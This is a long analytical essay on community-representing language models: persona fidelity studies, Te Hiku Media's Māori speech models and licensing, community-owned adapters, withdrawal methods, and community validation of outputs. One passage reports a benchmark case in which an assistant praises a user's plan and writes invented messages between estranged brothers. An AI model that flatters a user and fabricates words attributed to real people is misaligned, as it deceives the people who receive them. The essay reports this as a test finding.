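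These results come from three tasks in English, with about six ratings per text, so the researchers had only a few people from any one group to compare with. The models were not the most capable ones available in 2026, but the benefit from adding a profile had no relation to size within the range tested, from four billion to seventy billion weights. Larger models did match people better overall. Profiles improved the match for every group in models without the instruction training, so the problem may be how companies finish their models rather than the idea of a group-specific model.

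Personas can misrepresent whole nations too. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared Korean personas with a Korean survey and found an average gap of 29 percentage points across demographic groups. On one question about environmental policy, personas aged 60 and over were the least supportive age group, at 32%. Support among real respondents of that age was 53%, higher than among those in their twenties.

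### A community's mood and its reactions

A model may do well on one measure of fidelity and badly on another. *Necessary for What?* (2026) distinguishes fidelity in individual answers, across the whole sample and within each subgroup. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) found that giving a model personas could shift its errors onto small groups while its overall agreement with the World Values Survey stayed stable.

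Wen, Lim and Ma (2026), in *HANDLE WITH CARE*, looked for a similar gap between a community's general mood and its reaction to a particular event. CARE here stands for Community-Aware Reaction Evaluation and is unrelated to the CARE principles for Indigenous data. They gathered 9,947 comments by members of 207 Reddit communities on 2,166 Covid-related news articles from 2020. Two Google models then wrote a comment on each post. One version of the prompt did not mention the community, another named it, and the third also included the community's description of itself and an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-5 labelled the tone of every real and generated comment, and the researchers used the tone to classify its attitude as positive, negative or in between.

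Naming the community clearly improved the overall profiles. The generated comments better reflected which communities were gloomier than others and which had more mixed reactions. On single posts, naming the community changed little:

| Source of the comment | Attitude matched the community's | Share of comments that were sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no community named | 0.63 | 37% |
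| Gemini 2.5 Pro, community named | 0.62 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with description and reasoning | 0.60 | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, no community named | 0.59 | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, community named | 0.63 | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with description and reasoning | 0.62 | 23% |
| The community's most upvoted comment | 0.68 | 24% |

The sarcasm column shows the problem. About 22% of real comments were sarcastic, and with the longest prompt both models matched that rate almost exactly. But the prompt did not make either model better at matching the tone of a given post, and it made Gemini 2.5 Pro worse. Much of the models' sarcasm was apparently attached to the wrong posts.

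Wen and colleagues' word "collapse" is too strong for the results on single events. Even the community's own favourite comment matched in tone only 68% of the time, presumably because members disagree, and randomly chosen tones matched 40%. Models at around 62% had little room to improve. They had more room on another measure, which compared how real and generated comments ranked the posts from most negative to most positive. There, the favourite comment reached a correlation of 0.57. Naming the community raised the correlation from 0.13 to 0.34 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and from 0.27 to 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The name helped, but not very much and not everywhere. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it improved the match in tone for 79 communities and worsened it for 85.

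The test covers English posts on one subject in one year, and two models from one company. Its labels came from another language model, although three annotators accepted nearly all of a sample of them. It also tests only prompting, and a model fine-tuned on a community's own posts might do better on single events, as the party models in *CommunityLM* did on single politicians. Still, the finding matters for most uses of a group's voice. An official who asks what a neighbourhood thinks usually wants its view of a particular clinic or road, and she can learn little about that from the neighbourhood's general attitude.

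### What the comparison is with

Every figure so far depends on what the researchers treated as the truth about the group. Wen and colleagues used up to five of the most upvoted comments under each post. A model that matched these comments perfectly would be faithful to the people who comment and vote, and to the opinions they upvote. In the invented case of the 10,000 descendants of refugees, only 400, or 4%, posted on the forum. The same problem affects *Modular Pluralism*, whose default models learned from news and Reddit. Wang and colleagues point out that online text is unlikely to represent cultures that prefer speech to writing, or the 37% of the world's population who, by the estimate they cite, have never used the internet.

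A well-run survey avoids some of this, because the researcher chooses whom to ask, but its average can describe a view that nobody in the group holds. Occhipinti and colleagues give the example of a crude Reddit comment attacking men who tell women what to do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated how offensive it was on a five-point scale, and the two groups had the same average. All four men chose the second or third point. Two of the women found the comment not offensive at all, one chose the middle point and one found it very offensive. Someone who saw only the average would think the women were mildly bothered, though none of them chose the second point.

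*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) makes a similar complaint. "Das Man" is the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" of common opinion, as in "they say it will rain". The paper found that a persona tends to echo the most common view associated with a group, which makes the group look far more united than it is. The answers were also often inconsistent between levels of grouping. For example, a model's estimates for older and younger women might be impossible to combine into its estimate for women.

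Matching the full spread of survey answers would fix this problem, but the model would still be limited to the questions the survey asked. A driver asked to choose between nine-hour and ten-hour shifts may think the real problem is unpaid waiting at the docks. She could say so in a meeting, but the survey doesn't record it, so a model trained only on the survey has no evidence that anyone holds this view.

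### Whether outsiders can know a group better

Members can be wrong about their own group. Suppose a church committee believes that 80% of members keep the Lenten fast, and builds a model on that belief. A sociologist of another faith surveys 400 randomly chosen members and finds that 55% keep it, with a margin of error of about five points. A model based on her survey will represent the members more accurately, even though only the committee's model has provenance and endorsement.

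Some evidence supports her. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) draws on a 2022 Pew Research Center survey in which American partisans rated their own party more favourably than the other on traits such as morality and open-mindedness. We would expect this result if insiders idealise their own group, but also if outsiders are unfair, and the ratings alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

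In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the bolder claim that language models can predict a group's overall judgement on a subjective matter better than people can, even members of that group. They argue that the conditions for this are common. Part of the reason is that members who guess what their group thinks rely heavily on their own opinions and their friends', so their guesses vary more than a model's estimates. Amin and colleagues do not claim that models have lived experience, and they accept that human judgement remains essential in some cases.

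Their claim is compatible with the findings of Occhipinti and colleagues. A model's estimate of a group's answers may be more accurate than one member's guess, yet less accurate than it would have been if the prompt hadn't named the group. The claim also concerns a narrow task. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) found that personas came closer to the overall spread of people's answers than a model with no information about those people, but were not reliable stand-ins for individuals.

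The advantage is also likely to be smallest where people most want a group's voice. Peng and Yang (2025) conclude in their research review, *RECALIBRATING THE COMPASS*, that simulated opinion does well on issues that people discuss widely online, when the prompt gives enough context. A small community's dispute over its burial ground is not widely discussed online. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that personas succeed more often on questions where people broadly agree. A group has less need for a separate voice on those questions.

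Models built by outsiders can also idealise a group. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (Prama, Danforth and Dodds, 2025) compares how seven models and members of the groups concerned answered questions about politics, religion and gender in Bangladesh. Three Bangladeshi annotators judged that the people had answered fully about 87% of the time, and the best model, GPT-5, 61.7%. The models also wrote more cheerfully than the members, using words such as "harmony" and "freedom" more often and "violence" and "corruption" less. The questionnaire was small, and a full answer is not necessarily a typical one, but the difference in tone suggests that the models idealised the groups. A commercial model may flatter a church because its makers trained it to be agreeable, whereas a committee of the church's own members may do so out of loyalty.

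The sociologist was more accurate because she had surveyed the group's members. Outsiders who have good data usually got it by asking insiders, and by asking more of them than the group's own leaders had. So her success doesn't support building a model without the group. It does show that a committee's approval is weak evidence that a model represents the group accurately, which matters when a panel of members checks a model's answers.

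Alternatively, the committee may not have made a mistake. Its answer of four in five is wrong if a visitor asks what members do. But if he asks what the church stands for, he wants to know about a rule that members accept and often break, and counting who broke it last year would not answer his question. Groups have good reason to describe themselves by the rules they accept, although leaders can also do this to conceal dissent. The sociologist's model might well respond to "Does your church fast in Lent?" with "About half of us do", which describes the members accurately but is a poor statement of what their church teaches.

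## Models that communities build, license and withdraw

A group that distrusts how outsiders portray it can build its own model. This gives the group self-representation, meaning that it decides whether, where and how anyone portrays it. To build the model, the group needs texts or recordings, people who can train a model on them, and computers. It also needs a licence that sets terms for everyone else, and a way to withdraw the model if it later changes its decision.

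A Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand has come closer than most groups to controlling its own AI models. The models transcribe speech and don't express opinions, but the station has had to decide who holds the recordings, who judges the software and who may use it. A group building a model of its own views would face the same questions.

### How Te Hiku Media built its models

Te Hiku Media, in the town of Kaitāia, belongs to five tribes and dates from December 1990. Its staff tell its story in *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022). For years they interviewed elders who had grown up speaking Māori and taped important community meetings. In May 2013 elders and other native speakers met and passed two resolutions that started the station's move to digital technology. It launched its own website for the archive in 2014, partly because 84% of the tribes' members live outside the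 region.

By 2017 the station had digitised thousands of hours of sound, and transcribing it by hand was slow. In 2018 it won a government grant to teach computers Māori, which required recordings with matching text. Hardly any existed. According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, the station first explained the project to elders and asked them to read phrases aloud. It then opened the work to children, learners and anyone else who wanted to help. In ten days more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases.

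The recordings came to over 300 hours of speech, or about five seconds a phrase. *Indigenous ASR* (Mahelona and Jones, 2020) credits them with making the first automatic speech recogniser for Māori possible. The readers knew a machine would learn from their voices, and they contributed under a licence that allows the recordings to be used only for the benefit of Māori. The people whose New Testament readings Meta collected had no such assurance.

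In 2017 Google, Vodafone and the Māori Language Commission ran a campaign that gathered more than 67,000 place names for an app to teach people to pronounce them. Waatea News (2022) reports that Google eventually told its partners it could not deliver the app because its voice platform could not recognise Māori. Jones, who heads Te Hiku, considers this a lesson in data sovereignty.

The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate, the number of words it gets wrong, leaves out or adds for every hundred words spoken. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, report that Te Hiku's rate fell from 27% to 10% as the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000 and the team changed to a newer design. They work for Te Hiku and tested the software on sentences the station had chosen. Cleary (2024), in *Future-proofing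 te reo with data science*, repeats a claim from Time magazine that the software is 92% accurate and does better than similar attempts by big technology companies. The 92% figure is plausible given Te Hiku's own results, but a fair comparison with the companies would require testing all the software on the same recordings.

The station once held back a model whose error rate had improved. An earlier version tended to miss the words of a second speaker in an interview, so the team trained a new one that did better when the speaker changed. Two or three language specialists then read its transcripts. In the station's home region, native speakers often pronounce *wh* as *h*, so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo" but is still spelled with *wh*. The old model had handled this, but the new one sometimes turned *whakamua* (forward) into *haka mua*, which makes no sense.

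The specialists refused to release the model because it failed on the speech of the people it was for. They were willing to tolerate another new fault, a confusion between the tense markers *ko* and *kua*, because either word could be grammatical in the affected sentences. The team suspected that the failure came from 930 hours of added English, in which the sound *h* is almost always spelt with an h. The team then added about 90 hours of Māori with a lot of regional variation and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between the two languages. This fixed the problem, and the error rate fell further.

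A company that looked only at the error rate would probably have released the earlier version. The episode is good evidence that it matters who has the final say, though the account is the station's own. The reviews needed engineers as well as people who knew the dialect. Eleven people worked on data science at Te Hiku, nine of them Indigenous.

### The refusal to sell and the Kaitiakitanga licence

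Outside companies wanted to buy the recordings, but Te Hiku refused to sell them. Under the policy in *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*, it will not release Māori data openly, but will consider requests to use the data or the tools under *tikanga*, Māori customs and practices. Te Hiku regards itself as the *kaitiaki*, or guardian, of the recordings rather than their owner, and so believes it has no right to sell them for its own gain.

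Many programmers would object that free release helps everyone, including Māori developers who would otherwise have to start again. Te Hiku replies that most Indigenous people lack the computers and staff to benefit from free data, so the advantage would go mainly to companies that have both. This is a strong argument for restricting large foreign companies, but a weaker one for restricting a Māori student with a laptop, who must now apply to the station. Te Hiku does acknowledge that a people that hides its knowledge from outsiders may also keep it from its own members.

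The Kaitiakitanga licence sets out the policy that anyone who uses the data must respect the *mana* (authority) of the people it came from, and that any benefit must flow back to them. Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers the online service that lets other people's software use the station's models. It extends guardianship to models derived from the data and to the tools built from them. It also bans using the service for surveillance, tracking people or building collections of Māori text or speech. Without the last ban, a company could use the service to transcribe its own recordings and end up with something close to what Te Hiku had declined to sell.

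People who send recordings to Te Hiku Media's transcription service keep guardianship of them. When people practise their pronunciation on its Rongo app, however, Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of their recordings and may train its models on them, for purposes that fit the licence and support the language. A commercial app would also ask learners for their recordings, but for much broader purposes.

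Te Hiku calls its licence a living document that will change as necessary, so a business can't be sure what it will be agreeing to next year. Courts might also struggle with a duty to follow "values". Taiuru based five further licences on Te Hiku's, but in *Māori Data Sovereignty Licences* (2021) he raises a more fundamental objection, that discussions of Māori data sovereignty usually rely on European views of Māori society and on licences that contradict Māori sovereignty. A licence works through contract and copyright, which are the coloniser's law. A people could avoid that contradiction by relying only on its own law, but it would then have little power over a company in California.

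Te Hiku answers to five tribes, but the people who read phrases for it came from around the country. They agreed to the licence for their own recordings, which does not make the station guardian of the language for every other tribe.

### An African licence and what it builds on

The Esethu framework, from South Africa, puts more weight on income. In *The Esethu Framework*, Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) tried it on isiXhosa, which has about eight million native speakers in South Africa. The project paid four men and four women to record themselves reading from a government magazine, which produced ten hours of speech.

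Researchers may use the recordings for free under a standard non-commercial licence. Companies need a separate licence, which is free if they have their headquarters in an African country or their largest shareholding is African. A bank in Nairobi could therefore build a commercial product on isiXhosa voices without paying. Rajab's team accepts this because it wants to help African language technology in general as well as isiXhosa speakers. Other companies must pay, and the organisers must spend all the income on recording more isiXhosa or, if they agree, another African language.

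It is unclear how much money this would raise. The paper projects that reinvested fees could expand the ten hours of speech to 893 within a year, with monthly income starting at 1% of the dataset's original cost and growing by 20% a quarter. Taken literally, those figures add up to about 16% of the original cost over the year, enough for roughly an hour and a half of new speech at the same price. The projection must depend on something else, perhaps a large number of paying customers.

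Rajab and colleagues present the licence as a way for communities to keep control. But the commercial agreement is a contract between two parties, and the published extracts give neither the speakers nor any isiXhosa institution a vote. The free licence is also hard to withdraw, because it is a Creative Commons licence, which is irrevocable for anyone who follows its terms. The organisers could stop distributing the recordings, but researchers who already had them could go on using and sharing them.

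To show that the data were useful, the team used them to train an adapter for Meta's Massively Multilingual Speech model. Training on less than eight hours of new speech reduced the word error rate from 35.6% to 31.0% in a test with two speakers and 40 minutes of audio. The project obtained its own recordings with care, but most of the recogniser's ability comes from Meta's model, whose makers did not take such care in obtaining theirs.

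Te Hiku depends less on outsiders, but it still relies on them for designs and money. Its first recogniser used a design from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and a later one used a design from the chip company NVIDIA. Most of its money for this work has come from the state. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes Te Hiku's main project as a seven-year government-funded programme, the only one of its kind not led by a university.

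A model trained from scratch doesn't depend on anyone else's weights, but it can perform poorly. Lelapa AI, where several of the Esethu researchers work, trained InkubaLM this way on isiXhosa, isiZulu, Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba. It is a small language model, with 400 million weights. *Towards Model as a Library* (Fendji, 2026) cites it as evidence that a small model trained on carefully chosen data can match or beat much larger ones. The results in *Lugha-Llama* (2025) cast doubt on that. In one test, a model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. InkubaLM scored between 33.2% and 34.0% in its own five languages, and random guessing would score about 33%. The instructions were in English, which may have put it at a disadvantage, but a model that performs at this level could not explain a people's views to anyone.

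Narrower tools need far fewer resources. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) describes how the researchers Keegan and Eng made a synthetic Māori voice from under eight hours of good recordings, using free software that runs offline on a single machine. A group that wants a voice for a dictionary can do most of the work itself, but a group that wants a model that can discuss marriage or fishing quotas will almost certainly have to start from somebody else's base model.

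### Adapters that communities own

Some researchers accept this dependence and propose that communities own the adapter instead. In *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2024), Varshney argues that large AI companies tune their models to values they assume to be universal, and that communities should be able to replace these with their own. Most communities can't afford to retrain a whole model or collect human ratings on a large scale, but they can afford an adapter. He therefore proposes a public library of adapters that express the values of different communities. A controller program would choose one or more adapters for each question, depending on the situation.

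The size of an adapter shows why this is practical. Suppose a base model has 7 billion weights in 32 layers, and a community adapts two square tables of 4,096 by 4,096 weights in each layer. At rank 16, each table needs one added table of 4,096 by 16 and another of 16 by 4,096:

- for each adapted table, 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights
- for each layer, 2 × 131,072 = 262,144 weights
- for the whole model, 32 × 262,144 = 8,388,608 weights

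The adapter has about 8.4 million weights, or 0.12% of the model. At two bytes each, the adapter takes up about 17 megabytes and the base model about 14 gigabytes. The community can keep the adapter on a cheap memory stick, but anyone else who gets hold of it can do the same. An adapter works only with the base model it was made for, so if the operator moves to a newer model, the community has to train again.

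Varshney takes his idea of a library from Hindu thought, which he describes in the writer Shashi Tharoor's words as a library where "no book ever goes out of print". This suits a tradition that welcomes argument, because people can revise their values without erasing earlier versions, but it doesn't suit a community that wants to withdraw its adapter. His plan makes the adapters open to all and includes no procedure for removing one. It also gives considerable power to whoever runs the controller, which could ignore an adapter that a community had trained carefully, or select it to tell jokes.

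Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, add the power for communities to withdraw their models. They think it is not enough for companies to consult people. About a thousand Americans gave their views on the principles that should guide Anthropic's models, and the company adopted only one of the principles they voted for. Peter and Devlin also think that Varshney treats adapters as a solution for every situation, so they work through a hypothetical case in detail.

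A game studio wants characters who can talk freely with players. It runs one language model for all of them and applies a different adapter for each character's background. Each community trains its own adapter, on texts it has already written or on answers its members have labelled, and licenses it to the studio without handing over the texts. The studio controls the plot, but a community can revoke the licence if it finds a storyline insulting.

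The case is attractive because the community can credibly threaten to withdraw something the studio wants. But the strength of that threat depends on how the studio delivers the game. If the characters run on the studio's servers, the studio can stop using the adapter the day the community withdraws it. If the studio has already sold two million copies with the adapter on the disc, the community can at most stop future sales. The studio might also have used the adapter to generate 50,000 lines of dialogue in advance, and then it no longer needs the adapter.

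A second difficulty is deciding who counts as the community. Peter and Devlin would let any faction that dislikes the official adapter make its own, such as bankers who break away as "bankers for Bitcoin". This protects dissenters, but it also lets a studio that has lost one licence look for a splinter group willing to grant another. They do reject combining an adapter for the elderly with one for the working class and treating the result as the voice of elderly working-class people. Those people might be wary of officials in a way that neither adapter captures, and the studio would have an excuse never to ask them.

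Peter and Devlin acknowledge that nobody has tested whether communities would be satisfied with the portraits they can train, or whether a small adapter can overcome the prejudices of the base model. Many groups also lack the time and money to try. The studio may still need to filter what the characters say, for example if a community's adapter encourages violence against others, so it keeps some power over the portrait. For software that advises voters, Peter and Devlin would have parties and citizens work together on a shared model under central oversight, because they fear that letting each party deploy its own would create echo chambers.

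### Taking a model back

Suppose an Indigenous nation has licensed its adapter to a museum and later wants it back. Three things may survive the withdrawal: existing copies, models trained on the adapter's output, and whatever the base model learned about the nation from the web. The nation can try several ways to withdraw the adapter, from notices that rely on goodwill to changes in the weights.

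The weakest is a provenance label. Local Contexts, an organisation that works with Indigenous communities, provides labels that a community can attach to its material, such as one showing that people should hear a story only in a certain season. In 2025 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2890, a recommended practice for recording where Indigenous peoples' data come from. Labels prevent honest mistakes if they stay with the material. Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* describes a New Zealand government laboratory that writes the licence into each image or report to keep the conditions with it. As with the museum's winter stories, though, the conditions are lost once a developer trains a model on the material. If the nation changes the label to "withdrawn", old copies will still carry the old label.

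A licence binds the people who accepted it. The nation's contract could require the museum to delete the adapter on request, along with any saved answers and any model trained on them. Unless the contract covers the answers and those models, the museum can give up the adapter and keep most of its value. A licence does not bind a stranger who found a copy online and never agreed to the terms. To act against the stranger, the nation would have to find them, pay a lawyer and rely on copyright, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights.

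With gated access, people must identify themselves and accept the terms before they can download a model, and some owners also review each request. This deters casual misuse and gives the nation a list of people to contact when it withdraws the model. But one dishonest person on the list can defeat the restriction by sharing the model. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly.

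The nation has much firmer control if it keeps the adapter and runs it on its own server with an openly available base model. The museum's screen then sends questions to the server and receives answers. The nation can withdraw by switching off the museum's access, and no copies of the adapter exist elsewhere unless someone has broken into the server. The museum may have saved the answers, though, and with enough of them a developer can train an imitation. Limiting the number of questions slows this down, and Te Hiku's ban on building Māori collections makes it a breach of the licence. Hosting also costs money every month, and a small nation may not have anyone to repair the server at weekends.

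A removable module is useful when an operator insists on running everything itself, as it would in a large ensemble. The Allen Institute for AI, an American research organisation, released one such design, FlexOlmo, in 2025. Each data owner trains a separate part of the network, called an expert, alongside a shared public model that stays fixed. The operator joins the experts together and can later leave any of them out without retraining the rest. If an owner withdraws, leaving out its expert removes what the model learned from the owner's data through that expert.

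An ordinary adapter is also removable, as long as the operator keeps it separate. To make the model run faster, operators sometimes add the adapter's numbers to the base model's and save only the sum, which leaves no separate file to remove. Fendji's unbuilt design for voice-operated forms would store each word that a community teaches it as a separate record of about 512 bytes, so deleting one word would leave the others intact. In all these designs, the operator has to carry out the removal, and the community has to trust that the operator kept no copy.

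Unlearning is meant to remove material that is already in a model's weights. Retraining the model without the material is certain to work, but would cost millions of dollars for a large base model. Cheaper methods adjust the weights until the model stops generating the material. These can stop a model from reciting a story to visitors, but it is hard to show that the story is no longer in the weights. In 2023 two Microsoft researchers tried to remove the Harry Potter books from a model, and others later extracted some of the content from it.

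Unlearning is the only method that tries to remove what a base model learned from the web. Te Hiku refused to sell its recordings, but OpenAI still trained its Whisper speech recogniser on other Māori speech it found online. Unlearning a group's portrait is harder than unlearning a novel, because a persona prompt draws on thousands of news reports, travel blogs and encyclopaedia entries. A model that had unlearned all of them could not answer a schoolchild's question about where the nation lives. The nation could more realistically ask a company to remove particular texts, such as its winter stories, but it would have to give the company a copy so that the company knew exactly what they contain.

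## Whether communities should curate, validate or veto

A group can have three powers over a model of itself. A group that can *curate* chooses the texts the model learns from, and the developer may not add others. A group that can *validate* judges the model's output, and the developer may not present any version as acceptable to the group until the group has approved it. A group that can *veto* may forbid a model or one of its uses, however good the model is.

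A group that fails a model at validation is asking for a better one, whereas a veto means it wants no model at all. The difference disappears if the group sets a standard that no model could meet, such as no errors in a million answers, so the group and the developer should agree on the standard before anyone builds the model.

Developers often only consult communities. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that communities should help to govern the AI systems that affect them. They use Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation", in which informing and consulting people count as tokenism because officials still make the decisions. They also warn that inviting people to take part without giving them power can amount to "participation-washing". By that standard, a community curates, validates or vetoes a model only if the developer has to follow its decision.

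### Choosing the texts

Members are usually better than outsiders at recognising which texts are theirs. A developer who collects everything published under a church's name might pick up a pamphlet the church later withdrew, a talk by a visiting preacher, and a parody. A few members could identify all three in an afternoon.

Some evidence suggests that a group's own words also make better training material. In *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models on about 4.1 million sentences of US news coverage of LGBTQ+ issues, and separately on about as many sentences from tweets. The tweets did more to reduce the models' preference for anti-LGBTQ+ stereotypes, and the amount of text can't explain the difference. But the researchers chose the tweets, partly by searching for hashtags popular with people campaigning against bills that restrict transgender people's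 rights. A gay man who supported such a bill would hardly appear in the collection, so whoever chooses the texts also decides which members of the group the model learns from.

Community members have their own reasons to leave texts out. A church's archive might hold 2,000 sermons, including 150 from the 1960s that defend racial segregation. The committee choosing texts for the church's model sincerely drops all 150 because nobody in the church believes them now. If a visitor then asks what the church taught about race in 1965, the model may well answer "We have always welcomed everyone", because it is based only on the other sermons.

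The committee did nothing wrong if it offers the model as a guide to what the church teaches today, but a guide to the church's history would have to include the 150 sermons. In either case, the committee can publish a list of what it left out so readers can judge the gaps. The committee also controls only the church's own model. A historian who finds the old sermons in a public library may train another model on them without asking.

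Even a perfect choice of texts does not determine how a model will use them. *JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026) tested Ansari, an assistant that looks up Islamic texts before it answers. Ansari advises Muslims and does not speak for them, but it depends on chosen texts in much the same way as a model that does. In one scenario, the user wanted to reconcile two estranged brothers by passing each of them affectionate words that the other had never said. Ansari retrieved a genuine teaching that permits a kindly untruth to make peace, told the user that the plan was praiseworthy, and wrote the false messages. The same underlying model, without Ansari's texts but with a one-page guide that forbade inventing quotations, refused and suggested truthful messages instead.

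Kadous and Olsen count Ansari's answer as a serious failure, but their judges were two other language models. A Muslim scholar might think the teaching covers the case. Someone who knows the tradition has to read the answer to determine whether it failed.

### Judging the output

Community members notice faults that automatic filters miss. For *"I wouldn't say offensive but..."* (2023), Gadiraju and colleagues ran 19 focus groups in which 56 disabled people questioned a chatbot about disability and commented on its answers. Participants rarely found an answer openly offensive, so a filter that looks for insults would have passed most of the answers they criticized. They objected to subtler stereotypes that they knew from daily life, such as the disabled person who exists to inspire others or who waits for a non-disabled rescuer.

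Qadri and colleagues worked with 36 people from Pakistan, India and Bangladesh for *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), a study of software that generates pictures. Participants found that the software failed to depict some things they asked for, treated the region's dominant cultures as the standard, and repeated clichés about the region's other cultures. Who sits on a panel affects which problems it notices. People from Pakistan and Bangladesh are well placed to notice when software equates "South Asian" with Indian, and an all-Indian panel of the same size might have missed it.

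Felkner and colleagues involved many more people but asked less of each. They asked 295 LGBTQ+ adults which stereotypes had harmed them, and turned the answers into 45,540 pairs of sentences that differ only in the identity mentioned, such as "lesbian" or "straight". A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50 means no preference. Developers can run this test on every new model without consulting the respondents again. But the respondents never saw any output, and a model could pass by avoiding the listed stereotypes while still portraying gay people in a way that none of the respondents would recognise as accurate.

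*Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues, 2026) proposes that speakers themselves sort errors into kinds, such as minor, offensive or "identity-erasing". The usual error rate counts every wrong word equally, but losing a click consonant in isiXhosa can matter more to speakers than an ordinary spelling mistake. Te Hiku's specialists made a similar judgement when they held back a model with a better error rate. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet tried their procedure.

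Religious institutions have recently begun testing models too. The Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI, or CEFE-AI, brings together researchers from Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva, universities with Latter-day Saint, Baptist, Catholic and Jewish roots. Gerrit W. Gong, who announced the group, belongs to the Latter-day Saints' Quorum of the Twelve Apostles, one of the church's highest bodies, according to BYU Magazine's *Gerrit W. Gong Announces AI Group to Address Religious Bias*.

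In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, a study for the consortium, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models everyday questions about matters such as grief, marriage and honesty. They also surveyed 1,125 US adults, who gave 11,250 ratings of whether they would expect the answers to mention religion. In every category, the models mentioned religion less often than people expected.

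This result is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. The team began with 343 questions and kept the 150 with the most significant mismatch between models and people, so the gap on those 150 is bound to be larger than the gap on the full set. The scoring is also very generous, since any mention of a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader earns full marks. CEFE-AI (2026), in slides for an interfaith forum, shows a long answer about happiness that got the top score of 5 because it mentioned Buddhism. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports that the researchers want models to recognise when religion is relevant without assuming that the user wants it. A model could get a perfect score by adding a line about prayer to every answer, which would go against that aim.

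More importantly for validation, the ratings came from the general public, and nobody asked Buddhists whether the answer about happiness described Buddhism fairly. Faith communities did help write the test. Jewish partners, for example, contributed questions about dress codes at work and choosing whom to marry. The consortium also has 1,300 questions on Latter-day Saint history and doctrine, and in its slides it asks other faiths to help write theirs. Until they do, the Latter-day Saints have the best test because they are the best organised. Newer models did not always do better than older ones on the Latter-day Saint questions, so a community that approves one version has to check the next one too.

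A majority on a panel can also overrule the members whom a model treats worst. If eight of ten reviewers give an answer 5 out of 5 and two give it 1, the average is still 4.2, even if the two are the only women present and the answer concerns women. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes standard tests of language models for averaging away such disagreements. An easy remedy is to publish how the scores were spread and who objected to what. Zaghouani recommends something similar for dialects, where reviewers may disagree about a phrase because they come from different towns.

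A panel that reads a sample of a model's answers can't rule out a low rate of bad ones. If members read 100 answers and find nothing wrong, the true rate of bad answers could still be about 3%, because at that rate a sample of 100 would contain no bad answers about one time in twenty. A model that answers 10,000 questions a day would then give about 300 bad answers a day. A panel is good at finding kinds of fault, especially if members choose the questions, but it can't guarantee that a model is safe to speak for them.

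### When another model rewrites the comment

When a group approves its own model in an ensemble, it approves only part of what users read, because a larger model rewrites the comments that the group's model produces. In *Modular Pluralism*, the larger model dropped much of the comments' content and added sentences of its own.

A Catholic diocese could approve every word its own model generates and still be misrepresented by an ensemble that uses the model. If a user asks whether divorced people can remarry, the diocese's model might generate a comment that the Church does not recognise a second marriage during the first spouse's lifetime unless it has found the first marriage invalid, but that divorced people remain members. The ensemble's larger model might then shorten this to "Some religious groups exclude divorced people."

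The diocese could ask to check final answers instead. That works for one group but becomes impractical with many. If each of ten groups independently objected to 5% of final answers, about 40% of answers (1 − 0.95¹⁰) would draw at least one objection. The operator would also need every group's approval again whenever it replaced the larger model, even if no group had changed anything.

More simply, the operator could show each group's comment unaltered, under the group's name, next to a summary labeled as the operator's own. Users would have more to read, but they could compare what the diocese's model generated with the operator's summary. If the operator shows only the summary, it should not tell users that the diocese has approved the answer.

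### Why a group might forbid a model

Some groups would refuse even an accurate model that their own members had checked. The argument for respecting such a refusal can't rest on the model's errors, and may not be able to rest on harm the group can prove.

In *Cultural Appropriation and the Intimacy of Groups*, Nguyen and Strohl look for another basis. They ask why outsiders should respect a group's wishes about its music, clothes or hairstyles when nobody has stolen anything and nobody can demonstrate harm. Their answer starts with couples. Nguyen and his wife have odd pet names for each other and a funny dance for when one of them is sad. If the couple would rather their friends didn't use the names, the friends shouldn't, and the couple need not show that it would hurt them. But the practice has to be their own. If the dance were the Electric Slide, they would have no say over who else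 performed it.

Nguyen and Strohl think that large groups can be intimate in a comparable way. Members who will never meet may still share practices that matter to them because those practices express their belonging together. They may therefore limit how outsiders use those practices, and their request to keep out, like "Please don't touch me", has force without further justification.

This applies to a model only if a way of speaking can be an intimate practice and the model lets any stranger use it at will. Both seem true of a community's prayers, teasing and forms of address for the dead, but not of a trade association's opinions on tax. The prayers and teasing express belonging, as do the forms of address, and a chatbot that offers them to tourists looks like an intrusion even if it gets them right. Nguyen and Strohl say much the same of medicine as I have of the tax opinions, since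 doctors practise it together but not as a way of showing affection for one another. They don't discuss models. They also set aside novels written from a group's point of view, which are probably the closest case, though they think their account would be a good place to start in thinking about them.

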